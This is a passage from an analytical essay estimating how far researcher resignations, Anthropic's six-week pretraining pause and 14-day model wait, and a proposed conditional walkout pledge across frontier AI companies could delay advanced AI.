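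Unlike most researchers who leave, Coxon intended not to take his skills to a competitor, but the loss of his labour almost certainly had a trivial effect on the field's progress. The earlier formula gives a delay of about four hours if the frontier companies have 5,000 researchers between them, Coxon did ten times as much useful work as the average researcher, his job stayed vacant for four months, and his replacement was 80% as productive.

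His resignation could have caused more delay by influencing policy than through the loss of his work. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. If the resignation raised the chance of such a rule by five percentage points (an invented figure), the expected delay is nearly two days, about eleven times the delay from losing his work. It would be shorter if Anthropic dropped the rule or its rivals did not wait.

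### The influence of those who stayed

In the weeks after Coxon left, researchers who stayed influenced their companies in more specific ways. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry after some researchers publicly criticised it. Staff also claimed part of the credit for moving OpenAI from opposing regulation towards working with legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

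AI researchers have influence largely because they are scarce. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep the best researchers. In this way, the threat of leaving should strengthen a researcher's complaint. But an employer may give way just to keep its researchers from joining a rival, even if losing them would not delay the technology.

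Executives had other reasons to change course. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy depends on what it sees in its own technology and how fast the technology is advancing. Other sources told Curi that companies expected some regulation and wanted to shape it. Staff pressure, safety incidents and public hostility all pushed companies in the same direction, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

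On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the trust it needed to keep its systems safe. Curi treats the dismissals as a sign of how much dissent the company will accept. The company may only have been punishing a leak, but colleagues who are unsure what is allowed may become more careful about what they share. Dismissal also removes a critic from the company, as resignation does, but at a time the company chooses.

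The only changes AI staff are known to have won concern donations and legislation. None has directly delayed a model, although an audit law could do so later.

### Six weeks as a yardstick

Anthropic's delay of its next training run is the largest recent slowdown whose effect anyone has estimated. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company put off pretraining from November to January because it decided it needed better model security and better alignment before training the next generation. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports. He called six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

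The slowdown is substantial for Anthropic's position in the race, but much less so for the arrival of the technology. Lifland estimated that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. He thinks the model underestimates the effect slightly. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants a much longer slowdown, which gives it some motive to describe this one as small. It was also founded by a refuser, Kokotajlo, after he left OpenAI.

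On this estimate, each day the training run is delayed sets back dangerous capabilities by one to two hours. If a pretraining researcher quits at an awkward moment and the next run starts three days late, the technology is delayed by about four hours. If colleagues cover the work and the run starts on time, the resignation causes no delay by this route. Resignations would have to hold up a run for about four months to delay the technology by a week, and a company would normally find replacements or reassign staff long before that.

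Lifland's estimate for the training delay is small partly because Anthropic's researchers kept working while the run waited, so it can't be applied directly to a walkout, which would slow the research itself. If half of Anthropic's researchers stopped for six weeks, and progress responded to labour as in the earlier worked example, the company would lose ten to twelve days of progress, four or five times Lifland's estimate. But rivals would carry on, so the technology would be delayed less than Anthropic would.

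The six-week delay may also have been less of a sacrifice than it appeared. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. But another commenter pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could add to the delay.

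A lasting rule slows development more than a single pause does. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait is only a third as long as the training delay, but it applies to every new model. A resignation is more like the one-time training delay, unless it leads to a lasting rule.

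### A promise to walk out together

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed how staff might avoid acting alone. Each researcher would promise to stop work on improving AI models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees at every frontier company made the same promise. The proposal leaves K and N open and lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

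Researchers could keep the promise by taking unpaid leave, walking out, or coming to work and doing only safety research. A website would check that each signer worked at one of the companies and keep the names secret until enough people had signed. Until then, it would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the companies. Before any of this, a survey would test whether staff would accept some version of the promise.

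The condition addresses an obvious weakness of individual refusal, which is that someone who quits alone gives up their job and probably achieves little. Someone who signs the pledge gives up nothing unless many others act too. The condition also limits how much rivals can gain. A commenter estimated in May that companies less concerned about safety were two to five months behind the leader. If one of these companies kept its usual pace while all the others stopped for a year, it would pass the point where the leader stopped within two to five months, so the halt would delay the technology by no more than that.

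But requiring every company to take part makes the pledge harder to trigger. If each of the seven independently had an 80% chance of reaching the required number, there would be only a 21% chance that all seven did. Leaving out the two Chinese companies raises this to 33%. In practice, a surge of signatures at one company would probably encourage people at the others, so the chances would be better than this if the pledge became popular and worse if it did not.

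The proposal lists serious practical obstacles. It has no safe way to confirm where a person works, because using a work email address could alert the company. People who walk out may lose their jobs, and those in the United States on common work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese staff may face pressure from their government as well as their employer. The survey would also probably need an ethics board's approval, and therefore a partner university or research organisation.

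The proposal's argument about publicity is less convincing. The argument is that many signatures would show governments how worried researchers are, and that few would also strengthen the case for regulation by showing that the industry will not restrain itself. But officials could just as easily conclude from a low count that the staff are not very worried. Signers also give up nothing until the condition is met, so a signature is weaker evidence of alarm than a resignation.

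The author could not lead the pledge project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up, but apparently nobody has. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published two months later, contained no such pledge. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the letter, wrote in a comment on it that no one involved was willing to stop unilaterally, which is the problem the pledge is meant to solve.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless he returned. He was back within a week. Their threat was not about the dangers of AI. They worked for a single company and could organise in days, and they risked very little because Microsoft had offered them jobs. A pledge to stop improving AI would have to succeed at seven competing companies in two countries, and the people who carried it out would have no such offer.

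Even a successful walkout might produce only a modest delay. If a fifth of the researchers at every company stopped work for three months, the companies could hardly replace them in that time, so nearly all of their labour would be lost. If progress responds to labour as assumed earlier, the delay would be nine or ten days, three to five times Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's postponed training run. It would be longer if many of the few people who direct the research joined the walkout, and shorter if AI models could do much of the absent researchers' work. The proposal's author thought in May that the companies still needed their researchers, but agreed with a commenter that time might be running out for a walkout to have a major effect.
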